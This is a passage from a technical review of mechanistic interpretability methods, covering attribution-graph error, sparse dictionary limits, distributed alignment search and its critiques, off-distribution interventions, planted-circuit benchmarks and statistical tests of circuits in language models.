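| Circle | Partial effect | Needs two or more outputs | Several related features |
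| XOR without its own direction | Effects can cancel on average | Fails | Only the two original features |
| Magnitude code | Affects several items | Reads only the largest item | Mixes the items |

Attribution graphs connect such features into an account of how the model produces an answer. The dictionary in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) is a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLP outputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can represent a computation that the model repeats over several layers.

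The graph for a prompt contains the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and their reconstruction. The strength of a link is the source's activation multiplied by its weight on the target, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming links. If a feature receives 6 units from other features, 2 from tokens and 2 from error nodes, the graph explains 80% of its input. The other 20% cannot be traced further because error nodes have no inputs.

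### How much the graphs leave out

The largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained had these errors:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error is larger for Claude 3.5 Haiku even with three times as many features. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend with size, and Haiku might need a much larger dictionary for a fair comparison.

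Small errors add up along a path. If 20% of the input at every step comes from error nodes, 64% of the influence avoids them over two steps, but only 33% over five. Ameisen and colleagues measure individual steps with completeness, which is the share of inputs that don't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's importance. They measure whole paths with the replacement score, which is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output entirely through features. For one prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes paths longer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

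In a stricter test, the 18-layer model ran with all its MLPs replaced by the dictionary. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, which were chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On one prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

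Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the 18-layer model and in the graph's version of it, and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, with diminishing returns, but made this divergence somewhat worse, especially in the size of the effects.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split features into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A concept can therefore look spread out because the dictionary divided it, even if the model represents it in one place.

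### What the remaining error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues had found that the error of a dictionary with n features follows a power law with a constant floor:

$$\text{error}(n) \approx A\,n^{-\alpha} + C$$

If C is above zero, adding features can never remove all of the error.

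Engels, Smith and Tegmark first used a linear map to predict the error from the activation x. A feature missing from the dictionary should be easy to predict this way, because if it has unit direction d and the other features are perpendicular to it, the error is d(d · x), a linear function of x. The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. This share fell as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn some of the missing features.

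The remaining, nonlinear error, however, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear error gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than those trained on the linear part. The original dictionaries also reconstructed much the same tokens poorly at every size.

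There are at least three explanations for what is left over:

- **Structure.** The model may use multi-dimensional or nonlinear features that a sparse sum of directions describes poorly. In support of this, features from earlier layers could predict part of the nonlinear error.
- **Noise.** Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain dense components, such as random noise, that no short list of features can describe. The nonlinear error does affect the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. But removing a component of that size could do damage even if it had no meaningful organisation.
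- **A poor dictionary.** Training may fail to find features that the same kind of dictionary could represent. Choosing better feature strengths for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the method of calculating strengths isn't the main problem. The learned directions could still be wrong.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) gives a clear example of a poor dictionary. It measures how evenly activations spread over the available dimensions and finds that attention outputs effectively use about 60% of them, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Dictionaries usually start from random directions, many of which point largely outside the space that attention outputs occupy. In a million-feature dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the features never became active. Starting the directions inside the occupied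 space and using a different optimiser cut this to below 1% and improved the reconstruction. Because the model was unchanged, the error this removed came from how the dictionary was trained.

A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a dictionary explains a model well. The error measures how much of the activations the dictionary misses, which may differ from how much of the computation it misses. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a dictionary could perfectly reconstruct all the activations in its training data and still compute them differently from the model. Even in a network with random weights, a dictionary can find features that look meaningful.

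## Searching for directions with interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction in an activation to patch so that the model's behaviour changes in a predicted way, whereas a probe learns to predict a label. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* for variables that no single neuron represents.

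### How the search works

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes an algorithm before looking for it in the model. For indirect objects, the steps could be:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here the algorithm works out whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the other name. The variable is the position.
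2. Choose where to look, such as the residual stream at the final "to" after layer 8, and how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy.
3. Run two prompts, a base and a source. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output when its variable takes the source's value. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to improve the match, keeping the model's weights fixed.
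5. Score the final rotation by the share of swaps that give the predicted output. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With R for the rotation and D for a matrix that selects the first k coordinates, the swap is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

When k is 1, this is ordinary patching along one learned direction. Boundless DAS, a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

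Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two neurons, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying x₁ from the source should make the answer true, but copying h₁ gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays false. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

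They then trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. In its first layer, DAS found variables for the two comparisons with an accuracy of 100%, where chance is 50%. The best groups of individual neurons reached only 60% to 73%. (These are the best of several runs, scored on training data.)

Researchers can mislabel a variable even when DAS gives it a perfect score. In a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences, DAS found a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split the same dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, one representing the identity of each word. Swapping in both words from another input also swaps in the relation between them, so the perfect score didn't show that BERT had already computed the relation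 at that point.

### A patch that opens a new pathway

DAS can also find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with two dimensions. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model reads it, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant: it is always 0, but any other value would change the output. Let the base activation be (1, 0) and the source activation (−1, 0):

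| What the researcher patches | Result | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because 0 replaces 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | The output changes |

The source and base differ by −√2 along the diagonal. Adding that difference along the diagonal changes both coordinates by −1, so a difference in the disconnected coordinate activates the dormant one. DAS optimizes only for the change in output, so its training can converge on the diagonal.

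MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction encoding the position of the names in the layer 8 MLP, which had shown no significant role in the indirect object circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. Each cell below gives the share of the logit difference that the patch removed, then the share of answers it flipped. If the first value is above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average after the patch.

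| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% / 0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% / 0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |

The MLP results match the two-dimensional example. Patching one direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Patching the entire MLP has no such effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

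Their search succeeded in the residual stream. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The direction they found there closely matches the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The residual stream is also a safer place to search because everything the model adds at that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

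The same problem appeared in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching one MLP direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" can change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part, and when they patched the whole MLP activation. They also studied ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along a single direction closely reproduced ROME's edits but had almost no effect without the disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

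### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations.

Wu and colleagues' first argument concerns a toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as truly representing x and the direction (1, 1, 0) as illusory. Wu and colleagues calculate that the third neuron fails the same test. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, patching that neuron gives an output of 5, but the output is only 1.8 when the disconnected part of its direction is removed.

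The calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, which a patch along its direction requires. With the rescaled vector, the patch gives 5, so the neuron passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The toy network therefore can't settle the argument.

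They are right that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, since natural activations can have components along directions that later layers ignore. The residual-stream direction had such a part, but removing it barely reduced the direction's effect. The MLP direction's effect depends much more on its disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also argue that an accuracy of 4.2% means DAS found nothing in the MLP. The logit measure can exaggerate small changes, since moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without affecting the answer. But that example describes a near tie, whereas the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it lowers it by roughly 1.6. Three components with effects of that size could together flip the answer.

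The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction that simply produces "Rome" would succeed. The indirect object test doesn't have this problem because it used new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues used DAS to search for the position of the names in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8. It scored 0% on each head alone and under 20% on heads 6 and 10 together, but about 48% on the combined output of all the heads. They conclude that the information is distributed across heads. But accuracy counts only interventions that flip the answer, so heads that each add a modest part of the signal would all score 0% alone. The result shows that no single head is enough to flip the answer, but it doesn't show that the heads encode the position jointly in some more complex way.

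Researchers mainly disagree about what an inactive component contains. In the two-dimensional example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both distinguish the prompts, and their effects on the second coordinate cancel. The model may have two real signals that the patch separates, or it may have no signal until the patch creates one. Makelov and colleagues think the second is more likely because they expect such directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained real signals that cancel. They accept that their view depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units. If a researcher may rotate activations across those boundaries, the distinction becomes much harder to defend.

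### Activations the model would not produce

Like the diagonal patch, other interventions can create activations outside the model's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They measured such shifts after three common interventions, including Boundless DAS on a model with 7 billion parameters.

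For many claims, a shift v is harmless if it does not change the output of the later computation f, meaning that f(x + v) = f(x) for every natural activation x. A researcher can test this by adding the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural activations and checking whether the output changes.

It is harmful if it produces the expected answer by a route the model never uses. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden neurons that chooses class A when their sum is above 0. They then add the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B:

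| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the shift | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs become class A, but one does so through neuron 3, which is never active on natural inputs. To detect this, Grant and colleagues move the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations and check whether the effect survives. The effect disappears for this input, but it also disappears for the other one, which became class A through neuron 1. The nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two kinds of A, where the network's sum is 0. The test can therefore reject a patch that works through a naturally active neuron.

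Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying harmful cases. Whether a case is harmful also depends on the claim, since an unnatural patch can still show that a direction is able to control the output. As a partial remedy, they add a term to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. In the 7B model, a small weight on this term reduced the shift without lowering accuracy.

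In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this problem with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had relied on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through planted pathways that pushed neurons into unusual activity. For subject–verb agreement, the share was 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B and 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B. The pathways were designed to be easy to trigger, so these figures don't show how common natural pathways are.

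Distance from natural activations was a poor indicator that a patch had succeeded by the wrong route. On the "he" or "she" task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so keeping patches close to natural values may not be enough. Liu and Chen were better able to detect successes by the wrong route when they held each MLP neuron in later layers within its usual range for the chosen answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

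In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen also made DAS avoid the direction it had first found and the main axis along which activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times and never depended heavily on such neurons, which suggests that the information lies along several directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did depend heavily on them. These may be natural examples of the problem, but unmodified models have no planted pathway to confirm this. The check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual, so it can't rule out natural cases of that kind.

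### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, so it can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. The obvious remedy is to replace the rotation with a flexible nonlinear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

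- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if inputs produce distinct activations, the map can assign each input whatever variable values the algorithm requires. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map implements the algorithm, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

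In practice, an alignment can succeed even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm for identifying indirect objects with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The alignment was 100% accurate for every model with random weights. Accuracy was low on names that weren't in the map's training data, so the map had largely memorised names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, but the theorem doesn't specify how well a map must generalise to count as an explanation.

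Linear maps followed the 410M model's progress more closely, improving as it learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they can't justify that conclusion formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. This is weak evidence that none do, since most searches have used linear maps.

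Results on the task of comparing two pairs of objects show the trade-off. The figures for neurons and rotations come from Geiger and colleagues, and those for nonlinear maps from Sutter and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a similar network:

| Type of map | First layer | Third layer | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 60% to 73% | 48% to 52% | – |
| Rotation | 100% | 50% | About chance, if the network is small |
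| Nonlinear map | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Over 80% |

Methods restricted to individual neurons miss most of the structure that a rotation finds in the first layer. The nonlinear map also appears to find both comparisons in the third layer, but it does well even in a network that has learned nothing. The network may have already merged the comparisons into its answer by the third layer, or it may still store them nonlinearly. Neither method can distinguish these cases, because the rotation would fail and the nonlinear map would succeed in both.

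Searching for a rotation can also produce false discoveries. DAS scored above chance even on an untrained network once Geiger and colleagues made its hidden layer far wider than its 16-dimensional input. Large language models have thousands of dimensions to search, so a high DAS score on one of these models also needs to be compared with the score on an untrained model.

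## Experiments that separate hidden structure from measurement error

Several experiments can show whether a puzzling result comes from the model or from the method, such as comparing a DAS score with the score on an untrained network. They work because hidden structure (an organised mechanism that the method can't detect) and measurement error should produce different outcomes.

| Test | If structure is hidden | If measurement is at fault | Work so far |
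|---|---|---|---|
| Planted circuits | The method finds simple circuits but misses redundant or overlapping ones | The method misses simple circuits too | Small models, mostly with little interaction |
| Untrained networks and shuffled labels | The real model and labels score clearly higher | Scores are about the same | Common for probes; tried on dictionaries for models up to 6.9B |
| Repeated searches | Circuits differ by exchanging parts that do the same job | Parts come and go independently | Models up to 1B |
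| Group ablation | Joint effects differ from the sum of single effects, and do so again on new prompts | The difference disappears on new prompts | Many chosen groups, few random ones |
| Matched training | A trend with size remains when only size varies | The trend disappears | Very small models, or models built to be interpretable |
| Sparse retraining | The sparse circuit predicts how the original model responds to ablation | It predicts only the sparse model | Comparisons of circuit size, up to 7B |
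| Held-out prediction | An account that includes the structure beats a simpler one on new interventions | The simpler account does as well | A few small tests |

### Planted circuits

The idea of testing a method on a well-understood system predates research on large language models. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular data analysis methods from neuroscience to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't recover how the chip organises its processing, and because that organisation was certainly there, the methods were at fault.

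Researchers can use a tool called Tracr to compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know in advance what each component does. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models are unlike trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, and none of its features are in superposition.

Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, rewarding the transformer for changing its answer as the circuit would and penalising it if a swap outside the circuit changed the answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary transformers than the weights Tracr produces.

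In a comparison of circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, on circuits that researchers had found by hand, could not show which of the two was better. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC. The gradients in these models were unusually small, perhaps because training continued until every swap gave the right answer. So part of attribution patching's poor result may be specific to this benchmark.

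The compiled programs also mostly lack interaction effects, the hardest problem for patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add up. A method could therefore score perfectly on these programs and still misjudge the name movers in GPT-2. Interaction effects may be larger in the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained, since these figures describe only the compiled versions.

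The planted answer may also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues' penalty applies to one outside component at a time, so it could miss two outside components that back each other up. When the team set components to zero instead of swapping activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, or just that setting components to zero is unreliable.

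A harder benchmark would include redundancy and superposition on purpose. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes close to this for superposition. Its five-layer models, trained on children's stories, let only a few neurons in each MLP be active at once. In the main model, the limit is 8 out of 8,192. This makes the neurons specialise. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model correctly predicted whether the neuron was active in new examples 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicts text equally well.

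Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. When one of the original neurons was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average activity in the dense layer. Each dense neuron was linked to about 150 original ones. They see this asymmetry as a sign of superposition, but most of it follows from the sizes of the layers, because linking each of the 8,192 original neurons to 20 of the 1,024 dense ones gives each dense neuron an average of 160 links.

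These numbers show which neurons are active together, not which ones have an effect. To test for effects, researchers could next patch the dense neurons one at a time and then in the groups of 20. If single patches miss a feature that the group patch recovers, the feature's spread across neurons explains the miss, because researchers already know the feature is there.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to measure how much error a dictionary can introduce. They trained dictionaries with the correct number of features and the correct number active, so a perfect solution existed. On average, the closest direction in a sparse autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true one. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. They argue that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with directions the model doesn't use, a problem Korznikov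 also studied in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A dictionary's failure to find a feature is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is absent.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, mainly uses ordinary language models and scores circuits by their faithfulness. These models have realistic interactions, but nobody knows their true circuits.

### Statistical tests of circuits

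Planted circuits can also show whether a test of circuits works. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, worked out what a perfect circuit should do and turned this into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
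- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers have added.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation, in a toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
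| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but they are far from arbitrary. Each was more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Some of their connections seemed unnecessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

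These failures could mean that a circuit leaves out backup components, or that it includes components that only seemed important because of noise. The compiled programs show that a complete circuit can pass, but only when its components barely interact.

The minimality test may reject a correct circuit. If two branches do the same job, a complete circuit contains both, but removing either one changes little, so each would count as unnecessary. Running the test on a planted circuit with a backup branch would show how serious this problem is.

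A pass also needs careful interpretation, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test detects no difference or dependence, and these are harder to detect with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

### Repeating the search

If a circuit describes the model, a search on similar prompts should find much the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and ran a gradient-based search on each sample. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

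$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

The average was 0.561. Two circuits with 20 connections each would have this score if they shared about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, or about 18 shared connections out of 20.

Circuits were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data, so this isn't clear evidence that larger models spread their computation more widely. Many of the circuits were also poor. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings in the instruction-tuned Llama, the indirect object circuits had a size of only 3 to 12 and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Searches that find no working circuit can easily fail in different ways, so their instability is weak evidence about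 the stability of good circuits.

Some of the instability comes from the model. Using exact patching in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so this approximation added noise to the existing variation.

Even exact measurements can produce unstable circuits if many connections have similar effects. Suppose one connection's effect averages 1 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so the connection is clearly important. But it may swap ranks with a connection whose average effect is 1.03 when the sample of prompts changes, and if the cut-off falls between them, only the higher-ranked one will enter the circuit.

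If two connections do the same job, a search may keep one on some samples and the other on the rest, so each should appear mostly when the other is absent. Connections that enter the circuit by chance should appear independently of each other. The average Jaccard index can't distinguish these patterns, but comparing the 100 circuits it was computed from could. A researcher could look for pairs that replace each other and then ablate both members. If the two are redundant, ablating both should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

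### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Finding the same structure in a random network as in a trained one doesn't show that the trained model learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge where the feature was active.

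The random copies of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a larger model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The random networks may do well because they preserve the identity of the input words. If "river" always enters the network as the same vector, random layers can still turn it into a recognisable pattern. A dictionary can learn a feature for that pattern, and "active on the word river" is an easy description to check.

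Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in the random copies. The trained models had learned something extra that the usual score did not reflect.

Comparisons with a random network also depend on how the network was randomized. Heap and colleagues made some copies of the trained model in which they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. On several measures, these copies were closer to the trained model than the model at its starting weights was. Comparing only with the starting weights would have made the measures look more informative than they are.

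Shuffling the labels shows how accurate a probe can be by chance, as long as the researcher repeats the whole analysis for each shuffle, including the choice of the best layer. Suppose the activations contain no signal and a researcher tests a probe on 200 examples at each of 80 layers. At any one layer, accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.5 points around 50%. The best of 80 independent layers would average about 59%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 50%. The best accuracies from the shuffled labels are therefore the right baseline for the best accuracy from the real labels.

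### Joint effects and single effects

Comparing a group's joint effect with the sum of its members' single effects separates several explanations for a weak result. The joint effect is about equal to the sum if many components each make a small contribution. As with pairs, it is larger than the sum if the components are backups for each other, and smaller if they form a chain in which each depends on the one before.

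Suppose 100 heads each add 0.02 to the logit difference, and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.05. No single head stands out from the noise, but the measured effects should add up to 2.0, give or take 0.5, and removing all 100 heads should also lower the logit difference by about 2.0. If the heads do nothing, both totals should be close to zero.

This comparison fails if the researcher uses the same measurements to choose the group. If 100 heads do nothing and the researcher picks the ten with the largest measured effects, those effects add up to about 0.9 by luck alone. Removing the ten heads together has no effect, so the negative excess makes them look like a chain of dependent heads. Measuring the ten again on new prompts would bring the sum back towards zero.

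A real excess can also be hard to interpret. With the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small ablated, the other 118 heads favour the wrong name. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated those heads and left the circuit intact, the logit difference fell by 1.44, so the same heads help when the circuit is intact. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 2.52 less than the sum of the drops from ablating each group separately.

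Shi and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed connections by replacing activations with values from other prompts. Removing every connection did less damage than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero, so researchers should check a group effect with more than one kind of ablation.

### Removing random groups

Nobody knows in advance which components belong together in a large model, but a researcher can remove random groups and look for unusual losses. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour, so the behaviour fails only when all three are gone. If a researcher removes k of the model's n heads at random, the chance of removing all three is

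$$\frac{k(k-1)(k-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)}$$

Removing 72 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random will include all three heads of a given trio about 12% of the time, while removing 14 will include them about once in 1,340 runs. The chance depends almost entirely on the share of heads removed. Removing half of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3 70B includes a given trio 12.5% of the time, even though that model has about 45,000 times as many possible trios. Identifying the three heads that caused a failure still takes more runs in the larger model, because more heads will be removed in the same runs by chance.

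Large removals are costly because they also disable other heads that the behaviour needs. Suppose it depends on j other heads, and the researcher removes each head independently with probability p. The trio determines the outcome only if all three of its heads are gone and all j others remain, which has a probability of

$$p^3(1-p)^j$$

This is highest when p is 3/(3 + j):

| Other heads needed | Informative runs when half the heads go | Best share to remove | Informative runs at that share |
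|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 256 | 38% | 1 in 199 |
| 10 | 1 in 8,192 | 23% | 1 in 1,122 |
| 20 | 1 in 8.4 million | 13% | about 1 in 7,400 |

Removing half the heads is therefore a poor choice for a behaviour that needs many of them. Keeping the heads that earlier tests showed to be essential makes more runs informative and lets the researcher remove a larger share of the others.

Larger redundant groups are harder to detect, even if the behaviour needs no other heads. Removing half the heads disables all members of a group of ten only about once in 1,000 runs. Removing 90% would do so in about a third of runs, but would leave only a tenth of the model's heads.

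A heavily damaged model may also work differently from an intact one. Once random removals have suggested a trio of heads, the researcher should therefore remove every combination of those three, including none, from the otherwise intact model, which takes eight runs per prompt. If the behaviour fails only when all three are removed, the heads are redundant under normal conditions. If it persists even then, either the trio mattered only in the damaged model or other backups remain.

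### Matched training

The comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5 couldn't separate the effect of attention type from differences in training data and recipe. Researchers would have to train new models to do this.

An experiment that isolates the effect of size would train models of each size on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer and the same kind of attention, and repeat the training several times from different random starting points. Larger models also tend to be better at a task, so the experiment needs two comparisons. The first compares models that have seen the same amount of text. The second compares the smaller model with an earlier checkpoint of the larger one that does the task about as well. If the larger model's circuits are more spread out only in the first comparison, skill may explain the difference better than size does.

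To isolate the effect of attention type, researchers would keep model size fixed and change how many query heads share each set of keys and values. Ablating one shared set can disable seven query heads at once, so they should also ablate heads in groups of seven in the model with standard attention. If grouped-query attention really concentrates circuits, its circuits should still appear more concentrated in this matched comparison.

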